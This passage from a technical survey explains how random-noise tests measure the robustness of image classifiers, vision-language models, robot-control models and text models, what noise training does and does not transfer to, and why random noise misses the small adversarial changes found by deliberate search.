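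A noise test is also only informative if the model needs the image. Saxena and colleagues checked this by removing the images, which lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level knowledge. The smallest Qwen model lost just 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro without images, so the slight average rise in its accuracy when the images were altered should not be taken as robustness.

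#### When the model doesn't give a usable answer

Unlike a classifier that always returns a label, a vision-language model can output "I don't know". Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, asked models whether photographs were likely to contain private information. On 1,796 clean photographs, Phi-3-V gave no clear yes or no for 127, or 7.07%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.4, the number rose to 601, or 33.46%.

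Baia and colleagues counted each unclear answer as "private", which they considered the cautious choice. They point out that this makes the model's score look more robust than its answers are. Testers should therefore report unclear answers separately.

LLaVA, another vision-language model in the study, always gave a clear answer and was robust to Gaussian noise. Under salt noise, which adds only bright specks, it called more public photographs private. Most of its mistakes were of this kind, and it rarely changed its label for photographs it had correctly called private. This is the safer kind of mistake for a privacy filter, but accuracy alone wouldn't show which kind a model makes.

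#### Changes inside the model

Noise can disrupt a model internally before it affects the answers. Rossigneux and colleagues studied a method that speeds up LLaVA by keeping only the image tokens that seem most important, out of the 576 its image encoder produces per image. After they added Gaussian noise with a stated σ of 0.1, only 13% of the original top 15 tokens (about two) stayed in the top 15. The original 15 moved by an average of 288 places, roughly what a random reshuffle would produce.

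Accuracy hardly changed under light noise, because neighbouring patches often contain nearly the same information and one can replace another. It fell sharply under stronger noise or when fewer tokens were kept. A good score under light noise therefore doesn't guarantee that a system can tolerate much more.

### Robot control

Performance falls most steeply in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, using the three highest levels of ImageNet-C's corruptions. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on the tasks that involve handling different objects, with Gaussian noise on the camera images. Each figure comes from 500 attempts.

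| Model | No noise | Level 3 (σ = 0.18) | Level 4 (σ = 0.26) | Level 5 (σ = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4 | 88.6 | 56.4 | 21.2 |
| OpenPi-0.5 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 58.4 |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 96.8 | 97.2 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| StableVLA | 98.8 | 95.4 | 85.0 | 64.8 |

VLA-Adapter-Pro did as well at noise level 3 as it did without noise, but it failed all 500 attempts at level 5. A tester who stopped at level 3 would have ranked it above StableVLA. Salt-and-pepper noise produced almost the same pattern, with success rates of 98.8%, 67.8% and 0%.

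One likely reason for such sudden collapses is that a robot acts on a long series of images, and a single bad movement can ruin the attempt. If an attempt takes 300 decisions and each has a 0.1% chance of causing an unrecoverable mistake, 26% of attempts fail. If noise raises that chance to 1%, 95% fail. This explanation fits the results on LIBERO's longest tasks, where no model succeeded in more than 25% of attempts at level 5.

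StableVLA, the researchers' own model, is a version of VLA-Adapter with a different connection between the part that processes images and the part that processes language. It was trained without noisy images. It doesn't outperform VLA-Adapter in every test. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, robots try to complete five tasks in a row. Under level 3 noise, StableVLA completed 2.02 tasks on average and VLA-Adapter completed 2.35, though StableVLA was ahead at levels 4 and 5.

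Success in simulation also didn't carry over fully to a real robot. OpenPi-0.5 handled level 4 noise almost perfectly in the table above. Fu and colleagues then trained it further for a real two-armed robot and added noise to the camera images at levels 2 to 4. Its success rate at picking up and placing objects fell from 100% to an average of 36.7%, while StableVLA's fell from 80% to 50%. These figures are rough, with only ten attempts at each level, but the drop for OpenPi-0.5 is too large for chance to explain. Fu and colleagues left out level 5 because the other models had done so badly in early trials at high severity.

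### Random character errors in text

For a language model, the closest equivalent of salt-and-pepper noise is to replace each character, with probability p, by a random one. Testers can also delete characters or swap neighbouring ones, which looks more like real typing errors. Random replacement damages a larger share of words than of characters. A five-letter word stays intact with probability (1 − p)⁵, so replacing 5% of characters damages about 23% of such words, and replacing 10% damages about 41%.

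Most language models read text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A single wrong letter can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces, so a change that a reader barely notices may alter the model's input considerably. But the surrounding words often make the original word easy to guess, much as neighbouring pixels do for a corrupted pixel in an image.

Errors in numbers and names are harder to detect from context than errors in ordinary words. If noise turns a dose of 15 mg into 75 mg, the rest of the sentence may not reveal the error, and the correct answer to a question about the dose changes. A tester who still uses the old answer will mark a correct reading as a failure. The safest options are to leave numbers and names unchanged or to check the altered questions by hand.

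## Does training on one kind of noise protect against others?

In experiments, training a network on noisy images usually helps it with similar noise, as long as the training isn't too extreme. It helps only a little with other distortions, often makes the network worse on fog and low contrast, and mostly fails to help with new photographs. This matters because training on noisy images is the easiest way to raise a network's score on a noise test. If that training also helped with other kinds of noise, and with fog, blur or new photographs, a good noise score would be evidence of how the network performs in untested conditions.

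### Networks that specialise in one distortion

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and neural networks classified photographs altered in twelve ways. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They gave 82,880 answers in all.

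Three networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when only the colours changed, but worse on the other alterations. One of those alterations was uniform noise, which adds to each pixel a random amount drawn evenly from a fixed range. When this noise was strong, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture a bottle.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each distortion. These specialists beat people by a large margin on their own distortions, so networks of this design can learn to cope with heavy noise. But the specialist in salt-and-pepper noise was close to guessing on uniform noise, and the specialist in uniform noise was close to guessing on salt-and-pepper noise. To a person, the two look much alike. (The study has no formal human results for salt-and-pepper noise, only informal comparisons suggesting that people would do about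 equally well on both.)

Training on more distortions didn't protect networks against noise they hadn't been trained on. Two further networks were each trained on eight distortions, including one of the two kinds of noise but not the other. They did well on all eight, but their accuracy on the other kind of noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained specifically on that noise.

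An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), suggests that networks may treat noise as part of an object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. Another possible reason is that a network can learn to ignore salt-and-pepper noise much as a median filter does, a method that doesn't work for uniform noise.

The training noise was also extreme. Geirhos and colleagues used salt-and-pepper noise at eight densities between 0 and 95%, replacing 44% of pixels on average. The strongest level in ImageNet-C replaces 27%. For uniform noise, they first turned each photograph grey and cut its contrast to 30%, so the noise hid more of the picture. A network trained on such noisy images may well learn a way of finding objects that works for only one kind of noise.

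### Milder noise and twelve distortions

Ford and colleagues trained with milder noise, and the protection carried over to other corruptions much better. For each training image they drew σ at random between 0 and 0.4, so some images had almost no noise. The table compares their noise-trained Inception v3 with an ordinary one on 12 of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, applied in memory. It shows the percentage of images labelled correctly, averaged over the five severity levels.

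| Corruption | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | +28.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | +28.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | +27.2 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | +13.0 |
| Pixelation | 42.8 | 51.8 | +9.0 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2 | 63.6 | +7.4 |
| Elastic warping | 46.8 | 51.6 | +4.8 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | +3.1 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 33.0 | +1.4 |
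| Brightness | 68.6 | 68.8 | +0.2 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | −6.0 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | −6.2 |

Training on Gaussian noise helped with impulse noise as much as with Gaussian noise, so the failure to generalize that Geirhos and colleagues found doesn't hold for all networks and kinds of noise.

Ford and colleagues report that training a network on Gaussian noise raised its average accuracy on other corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%. About two-thirds of that gain came from shot noise and impulse noise, which are similar to Gaussian noise. The overall average hides the fact that accuracy on the other nine corruptions improved by only 3.0 points on average.

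The losses on fog and contrast grow with severity. In the thickest fog, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 39.6%. The effect was even larger on CIFAR-10, where a network trained with noise of σ up to 0.1 was 19.4% accurate at the lowest contrast, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

On the released JPEG files of ImageNet-C, however, the two Inception networks perform almost equally on fog and contrast, averaged over the five severity levels. The noise-trained network is more robust to compression, which probably offsets its weakness in fog. A tester who used only those files could easily miss the damage from noise training.

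### Fine detail and coarse structure

Training a network on noise can make it worse in fog. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain this by the scale of the patterns that each distortion changes. Mathematically, any image is a sum of striped patterns, from broad bands that span the whole picture (low frequencies) to stripes a pixel or two wide (high frequencies). In natural photographs, the broad bands are much stronger than the fine stripes. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures the fine stripes more than the broad bands. Fog and low contrast mainly change the broad bands.

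Ordinary networks can classify many images using only fine detail. Yin and colleagues removed the coarse structure from ImageNet photographs until people could hardly see anything in them, and a network trained on what was left still classified about half of them correctly. Noise makes fine detail unreliable, so a network trained on noisy images learns to depend more on coarse structure. It then does better than an ordinary network on distortions that spoil fine detail, but worse on those that change coarse structure.

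To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues added one striped pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, keeping the size (L2 norm) of the change the same, and measured the error rate for each. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the broadest stripes. A noise-trained network made far fewer errors on fine stripes but slightly more on the broadest.

They also trained a network without noise, but with a filter in front of it that removed fine detail. This network was more accurate than the ordinary one under shot noise (74.5% versus 67.7%), but less accurate in fog (81.9% versus 90.0%) and at low contrast (69.2% versus 82.3%). This is good evidence for the explanation, because the network showed the same trade-off without training on noise.

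Frequency helps predict where noise training will do harm, but matching the noise's frequencies to those of a corruption doesn't always protect against it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on foggy images fell at every level of severity, including from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest fog. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but can't easily ignore coarse structure, which makes up most of the picture.

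Training on more varied changes worked better than training on noise. AutoAugment trains a network on images altered by a learned mixture of changes. Yin and colleagues removed every change that also appears in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, and the resulting network was still more accurate than the ordinary one on 14 of the 15 corruptions. It was 94.6% accurate in fog and 85.6% accurate under impulse noise, compared with 54.3% for the ordinary network under impulse noise. Average accuracy was 86.1% for the AutoAugment network, 82.9% for the noise-trained network and 77.3% for the ordinary network.

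Noise training barely improved the mean corruption error. Yin and colleagues set the ordinary network's score at 100, instead of AlexNet's, and the noise-trained network scored 98. In fog, the ordinary network's error rate was only 10.0%, so the noise-trained network's 28.1% counts as 2.8 times the baseline and cancels large gains on other corruptions.

### Does better tuning help?

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, argue that well-tuned noise training helps quite broadly. They further trained a ResNet-50 that could already classify ordinary photographs, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. The best noise level was a σ of about 0.5, stronger than any in ImageNet-C.

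Accuracy on the released ImageNet-C files rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. With the three kinds of noise left out, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 points.

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far heavier noise. Ford and colleagues used a different network, trained it from scratch, and added noise of varying strength to every image. The disagreement between Rusak and colleagues and Ford and colleagues is smaller than it sounds. Outside the noise categories, the gain was 4.8 points in one study and 3.0 in the other, and the two studies also used different versions of the test.

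The study also measured how much noise it took to make each network err. After training on Gaussian noise, the median length of the change needed rose from 39.0 to 74.8 for Gaussian noise and from 39.1 to 74.9 for uniform noise, which was not used in training. The similar figures make sense because a network's filters add up many pixel values at once. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random amounts has roughly a bell-shaped distribution, whether the amounts are Gaussian or uniform. A network that mostly responds to such sums therefore responds in nearly the same way to both kinds of noise when their strength is the same.

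A network trained on a benchmark's own noise levels can do better on that noise without being more accurate overall. Rusak and colleagues trained another network on exactly the five values of σ that ImageNet-C uses. Their figures imply that it was about 65% accurate on the three kinds of noise, against about 59% for the network trained with σ = 0.5, but on everything else it was only 45.2% accurate, against 47.1%. The overall scores hide these differences because they were almost the same, at 49.2% for the network trained on the five values and 49.4% for the other.

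Training with noise isn't the best approach for the remaining corruptions either. AugMix, which combines several chains of image changes, reached 50.4% on them without noise in training.

### New photographs

The distortions described so far were all computer-generated. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues checked whether robustness to such distortions carries over to unaltered photographs from new sources. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions.

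More accurate networks tend to do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues separate robustness from general accuracy. They define the effective robustness of a network f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the original test photographs, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new ones, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new ones that they would expect from an ordinary network with the same acc₁. Suppose ordinary networks that score 76% on the original photographs usually score 64% on the new ones. A network that scores 76% and 66% then has an effective robustness of two points.

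Effective robustness to corruptions correlated weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure behind the original test set. The correlation was 0.24, so one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, the correlation was −0.01.

It was higher on two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. Training a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on one of these sets by 4.0 points, and training on JPEG compression raised it by 6.3. Taori and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that video frames are often compressed and slightly blurred, so they resemble the artificial distortions more than ordinary photographs do. Noise training didn't help consistently on the other sets.

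These correlations use an average over many corruptions, so a particular corruption could still be a good predictor. Taori and colleagues looked for one and found none that worked consistently. Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness on several sets of new photographs, and the improvement was slight. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

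### A small share of noisy images

A network doesn't need much noise in its training data to learn to handle that noise. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of CIFAR-10 in which 0 to 100% of the images were noisy, repeating each experiment ten times. A network trained only on clean images was about 25% accurate under salt-and-pepper noise with a density of 0.2. When 10% to 20% of the training images were noisy, that accuracy rose to about 91%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91% or 92%.

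Training a network on a known kind of noise is an easy and effective way to protect it against that noise. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues also recommend the method for unpredictable real-world conditions, but they tested each network only on clean images and on the kind and strength of noise it had trained on.

The near-complete recovery also depends on the kind of noise. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a larger network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 77.5% at σ = 0.15 and 62.2% at σ = 0.25, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network on clean images. Salt-and-pepper noise with a density of 0.2 changes a mid-grey image by about as much as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.22, but it leaves 80% of the values unchanged, and a trained network can use those.

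### When does a noise score measure familiarity?

The researchers in these experiments knew which distortions their networks had trained on, but this is much harder to know for large models trained on images from the web. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that such images already contain common corruptions such as blur and JPEG compression, so high scores on ImageNet-C may reflect exposure during training rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar images. The benchmark uses six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data, and they proved difficult for models including Gemini and GPT-4o. Prior exposure may also explain why some vision-language models lose little accuracy under mild noise.

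Noise can also be added inside a model during training. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to some of a vision-language model's image tokens, blanked out others, and trained the model to recover the original information. Although the training images stayed clean, the trained models lost less accuracy when the test images had noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions. Familiarity with noisy pixels can't easily explain this, but the training also included other new objectives, which may account for some of the improvement.

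Whether it matters that a network has trained on the test noise depends on what the tester wants to know. If a factory camera always produces the same noise, a network trained on that noise is what the factory needs, and a high score on it is a good sign. The score is misleading when used to predict performance under other conditions. A score is better evidence of that performance if the training left out the test noise and similar noise, as it did for the AutoAugment network.

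When the training data are unknown, a tester can change the noise slightly and see whether the score drops. JPEG compression is one such change. It erased most of the gain from noise training in Ford and colleagues' network, leaving it about 39% accurate on the three kinds of noise. Rusak and colleagues' best Gaussian-trained network reached about 59% on the same files, so its robustness depended less on the exact form of the noise. Fog and low contrast are also worth testing for any network trained on noise, because the training is most likely to have done harm there.

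## Why does random noise miss small changes that break a model?

Random noise misses small harmful changes because it spreads over thousands of directions at once, and a small change causes an error in only a few of them.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues made the founding comparison between random noise and deliberately chosen changes, using handwritten digits. They searched for the smallest change that would make a small network, with two hidden layers of 200 units each, misread each training image. The changes had an average root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, and the network misread every altered image. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 is about 50% larger, yet the network misread none of the noisy images. With σ = 0.3, it misread 4.3%. In a separate illustration with σ = 1, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

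This comparison favours the search because it fitted each change to the network under test, but changes made for a different network also did far more damage than noise. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks with different layer sizes on the same 30,000 digits, then made changes for one network and enlarged them to an average size of 0.1. The other network misread 98% of the altered test images, while Gaussian noise of the same size raised its error rate only from 2.1% to 2.8%. A third network, trained on 30,000 other digits, misread 43% of the altered images. So the direction of a change matters much more than its size, and networks share many of their harmful directions.

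The gap also appears in simple linear classifiers, where the reason is easy to work out exactly. One linear classifier misclassified every image after deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.062, but it made no more errors on images with random noise of σ = 0.1 than on clean images.

### The calculation for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products and a constant:

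f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

It gives one label if this score is positive and the other if it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form a flat boundary. The shortest route from an image x to the boundary runs along the list of weights w, treated as a direction, and its length is

m = |f(x)| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Gaussian noise changes the score by w₁ε₁ + … + wₙεₙ. A sum of independent normal draws is also normal, and this one has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ converts the change in score into movement towards or away from the boundary. That movement therefore has standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The label flips if the noise moves the image towards the boundary by more than m, so for an image that the classifier gets right without noise,

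error rate = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t.

The noise has a total length of about σ√n, but nearly all of it moves the image parallel to the boundary, which doesn't change the label.

A colour image with n = 3,072 values might lie m = 0.5 from the boundary. With noise of σ = 0.1, the error rate is Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. A tester who tried a million noisy copies would have a 75% chance of seeing no error, even though each copy lies about 5.5 from the original, 11 times as far as the boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can move the image straight to the boundary with a change of 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009 per value, or about 2.3 of 255 grey levels, compared with 25.5 for the noise.

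The error rate rises very steeply with σ, as the table shows for the same image.

| σ | Length of the noise | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 16.6 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 15.9% |

Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes errors more than 20,000 times as common. But the error rate stays below 50% however large σ is, because half of all noise draws move the image away from the boundary.

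The formula leaves out clipping, which brightens black areas and darkens white ones. This shift is much the same in every draw, so it doesn't average out and can move an image towards the boundary or away from it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the gap to how the effects of many small changes add up. Suppose all 3,072 weights have the same size but not the same sign. If an attacker moves every value by one grey level in the harmful direction, the total effect is 3,072 times that of a single change. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only √3,072, or about 55, times that of a single change. Changes too small to see can therefore have a large combined effect, but only if their directions are coordinated.

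For the same reason, training on noise may give little protection against coordinated changes. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit network by moving every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction, and the network misclassified 89.4% of the images. Training on random changes to each pixel left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on the attack itself reduced it to 17.9%. However, a change of 0.25 per pixel is about four times what Szegedy and colleagues needed, so the noise training may have moved the boundary somewhat farther away, but not far enough to affect the result of such a strong attack.

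### Searching within a few random directions

A tester can also combine randomness with search, by picking some directions at random and then looking for the smallest harmful change that combines them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how large that change has to be. With k random directions, its length is about

m√(n/k).

(In the paper's own notation the factor is √(d/m), where d is the number of input values and m is the number of random directions, not a distance.)

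If k = n, the search covers every direction and finds the shortest route to an error, which has length m. If k = 1, the tester can only move along one random line, and the typical distance to an error is m√n. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved this √n factor for linear classifiers. In the example above, m√n is 27.7, or 0.5 per value. A mid-grey pixel turns fully black or white if it moves that far, so a random line will often leave the range of valid images before it reaches an error.

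The cases in between are more worrying. If k is 1% of n, the factor is 10. In the example, that means 31 random directions and a change of length 5, slightly shorter than the σ = 0.1 noise that almost never causes an error. Drawing more noise doesn't have the same effect as searching, because even the best of a million draws typically moves the image only 0.48 towards the boundary, just short of the 0.5 needed to reach it.

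For a linear classifier, the formula follows from projecting the shortest path to the boundary onto the space spanned by the k random directions. The projection is typically √(k/n) times as long as the path itself. Moving in the projection's direction approaches the boundary at √(k/n) times the rate of moving along the shortest path, so the distance to the boundary is √(n/k) times as long.

The theorem gives upper and lower bounds that hold with high probability. In Fawzi and colleagues' example, the bounds are within about 15% of m√(n/k) with 250 or more random directions. With one direction, they are very loose. For a single flat boundary and a probability of 90%, they are 0.31 and 33 times m√n. Much of this gap reflects real variation in the distance to the boundary, because a random line can run almost parallel to it. For the middle 90% of random lines, the exact range is 0.5 to 16 times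 m√n.

#### Curved boundaries

The boundaries of neural networks curve, and the theorem covers them only if they curve gently. Fawzi and colleagues measure this by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. If R is the radius of the largest ball that fits at the most sharply bent point, the curvature is κ = 1/R. The theorem requires

κm ≤ 0.2k/(ζn),

where ζ is close to 1 for large k but far above 1 when k = 1. Under this condition, the lower bound for a linear classifier shrinks by a factor of 0.875 and the upper bound grows by a factor of 1.45.

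The flatness condition is strict because noise that moves an image m closer to the boundary typically also moves it about m√n parallel to the boundary. Over a sideways distance L, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about L²/(2R), so over m√n it bends by about nm²/(2R). For the boundary to count as flat, this bend has to be small compared with m, so R has to be much larger than nm/2. The condition applies only to the boundary between the image's label and each nearby label, so corners where several boundaries meet can be sharp.

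#### Tests on real networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four combinations of network and image set, including VGG-19, a large image classifier, on ImageNet. For each combination, they used 1,000 images and searched for the smallest harmful change within random subspaces (all the combinations of k random directions), with k between n/4 and n/100. On average, this change was 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. Individual results varied more on handwritten digits, where n/100 is about eight directions.

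On ImageNet, n/100 is about 1,500 directions, so these results don't test pure noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) tested pure noise on 200 ImageNet images in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They increased the strength of random noise until VGG-19 changed its label in 1.5% of draws. The strength they needed was close to their estimate, which for noise with no preferred direction is a length of about 0.51 m√n. The formula Φ(−m/σ) gives 0.46 m√n for the same error rate, a good match for a network with such complicated boundaries.

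Harmful combinations don't have to look like noise, either. Fawzi and colleagues altered a photograph using only faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. The result looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "Pineapple".

### How flat are the boundaries of real networks?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested a different explanation in 2013. Adversarial examples might be extremely rare but close to almost every image, scattered through the space of images like rational numbers among the reals. Random noise would then miss them because they occupy almost no volume.

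Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a network's errors are not confined to isolated points, because when they moved an image steadily in a harmful direction, the network stayed wrong over a wide range of distances. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the space of images and found that errors from noise and from attacks lay in the same connected region, with a nearly straight edge, though some of their other slices looked more complicated.

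The newest measurements also contradict the idea that errors are isolated points, but they show that a single flat boundary is too simple a picture. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest error, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew only slowly, and for networks with ordinary training, even the fiftieth change was hard to see.

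A single flat boundary can't produce this result, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest route runs parallel to the boundary. A linear classifier with ten labels has nine boundaries between an image's label and the others, so the search would find at most nine directions. The networks' boundaries must therefore curve or bend around the image.

How much this helps a noise test depends on the shape of the boundary between those 50 directions. If there are 50 flat boundaries, all at a distance of 0.5, and σ = 0.1, the error rate is at most 50 times the earlier figure, or about 14 in a million, so noise still almost never crosses one. But if the boundary curves around the image at a distance of 0.5 in every combination of the 50 directions, noise will cross it almost every time, because the part of the noise within those directions has a length of about 0.1 × √50 ≈ 0.71. Measurements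 by Paiton and colleagues suggest a shape between these two, since the boundary moved farther away as they added directions.

They also found that the boundary curves less in random subspaces than in the ones their search had picked out. This helps explain why the flat approximation works well for noise, which moves inputs mostly in random directions, even though the boundary curves more in the directions that matter to an attacker.

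The approximation can still badly underestimate how often noise causes errors. The changes that Szegedy and colleagues found for their digit network had a typical length of 0.065 × √784 ≈ 1.8. If there were only one flat boundary at that distance, noise with σ = 0.3 would cause fewer than one error in a billion draws, but the measured rate was 4.3%. Some images are probably much closer to the boundary than average, and each image has several boundaries around it.

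The linear argument also predicts that attacks on larger images need smaller changes per value, since a change of length m alters each value by only m/√n on average. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shrinking the same photographs to different sizes. On one image set, the mean squared change needed to flip the label fell about 15-fold as the width rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The number of values rose 39-fold, so the distance to the boundary grew by a factor of only about 1.6. The paper does not settle whether the geometry of large images or the design of the networks causes this.

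### Few but large changes

On a mid-grey image, salt-and-pepper noise of density p moves each value it replaces up or down by 0.5. The resulting movement towards or away from a flat boundary has mean zero and standard deviation √p/2.

If the classifier spreads its weights over many values, this movement is a sum of many small independent effects and is roughly normal. The error rate is then about

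Φ(−2m/√p).

With p = 0.1 and m = 0.5, this is about 0.08%, the same as for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.158. In this case, it makes little difference whether the noise changes all the values a little or a few of them a lot.

The type of noise matters a lot when a classifier relies on very few values. Suppose a classifier looks at only one mid-grey value, and its label flips if that value moves by m = 0.3 in the harmful direction. At p = 0.01, salt-and-pepper noise moves the value by 0.5 in that direction, flipping the label, in 0.5% of draws. Gaussian noise of the same overall length has σ = 0.05 and would flip it in about one in a billion draws. Salt-and-pepper noise is therefore better at exposing a model that depends too heavily on single pixels. But if m were 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise would never flip the label, because a mid-grey value can move by at most 0.5.

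Salt-and-pepper noise also lowers contrast, which pulls every image towards plain grey. A linear classifier's average score moves with it:

average of f(x̃) = (1 − p) f(x) + p f(grey).

Suppose the plain grey image lies on the wrong side of the boundary, at a distance of 2. With p = 0.1, the noise moves an image at m = 0.5 to an average distance of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.25, which halves its safety margin before the random part of the noise has any effect.

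An attacker who can choose the pixels still has a large advantage. Franceschi and colleagues compared random and chosen changes by their total absolute size, using a noise distribution meant to resemble salt-and-pepper noise. By this measure, the best attack on a linear classifier changes only the value with the largest weight. Random noise has to be larger by a factor of roughly

n × (largest weight) / ‖w‖,

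ignoring the sign of the weight. For n = 3,072, the factor is 55 if all the weights are the same size, about 222 if they are random, and 3,072 if only one value matters. Their noise is a rough stand-in, since it changes every value at least slightly.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that errors caused by changing only a few input values are a natural result of dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, had already found such errors without using gradients. On small images, strongly changing one random pixel often flipped the label within a few tries, and on large images, changing about 50 random pixels was enough. Some of these changes pushed pixels outside the valid range, which salt-and-pepper noise can't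 do.

They then used the network's output probabilities to choose the pixels, which allowed smaller changes. On ImageNet, this method changed about 0.5% of the pixels on average.

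## What does a noise failure rate reveal about worst-case robustness?

Random noise almost never produces the smallest change that breaks a network, but a tester can often estimate the size of that change from the error rate under stronger noise. The estimate works well for ordinary image classifiers and badly for some networks trained to resist attacks. It doesn't guarantee the network's own robustness, though the same noise trials can give a guarantee for an averaged version of the network.

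### Two problems or one?

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) argue that errors under noise and errors under attack are separate problems. They trained networks to sort photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, and scored each network by dividing its accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones. Training on ten common alterations, including Gaussian noise, blur and rotation, raised the average score on those alterations from 0.85 to 0.97 but gave almost no protection against gradient-based attacks. Under an attack that takes many small steps, the score was 0.01, compared with 0.00 for an ordinary network.

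Adversarial training keeps making new adversarial examples as a network learns and trains the network on them. Four networks trained this way withstood attacks much better, but their average score on the ten common alterations was still 0.84 or 0.85.

Ford and colleagues take the opposite view, that noise and attacks find the same errors at different distances. Suppose a large region of errors begins a short way from an image. Noise moves the image a long way in a random direction, sometimes into that region, while an attack searches for the region's nearest point. On this view, adversarial examples differ from the errors found with noise only in being closer to the original image.

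Ford and colleagues and Laugros and colleagues both found that networks trained to resist attacks also cope better with Gaussian noise, but they disagree about whether coping with noise is evidence of resistance to attacks. In Laugros and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised the score for Gaussian noise from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96, and the score for blur from 0.78 to at least 0.91. The average didn't change because other scores fell, such as the one for low contrast, which went from 0.87 to 0.78 or below. Ford and colleagues' argument is about added noise and implies nothing about rotations or colour changes.

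### Predicting the nearest error

For a flat boundary at distance m, the error rate under Gaussian noise is Φ(−m/σ), as the linear calculation showed. A tester who has measured the error rate, μ, can solve this for the distance:

m = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

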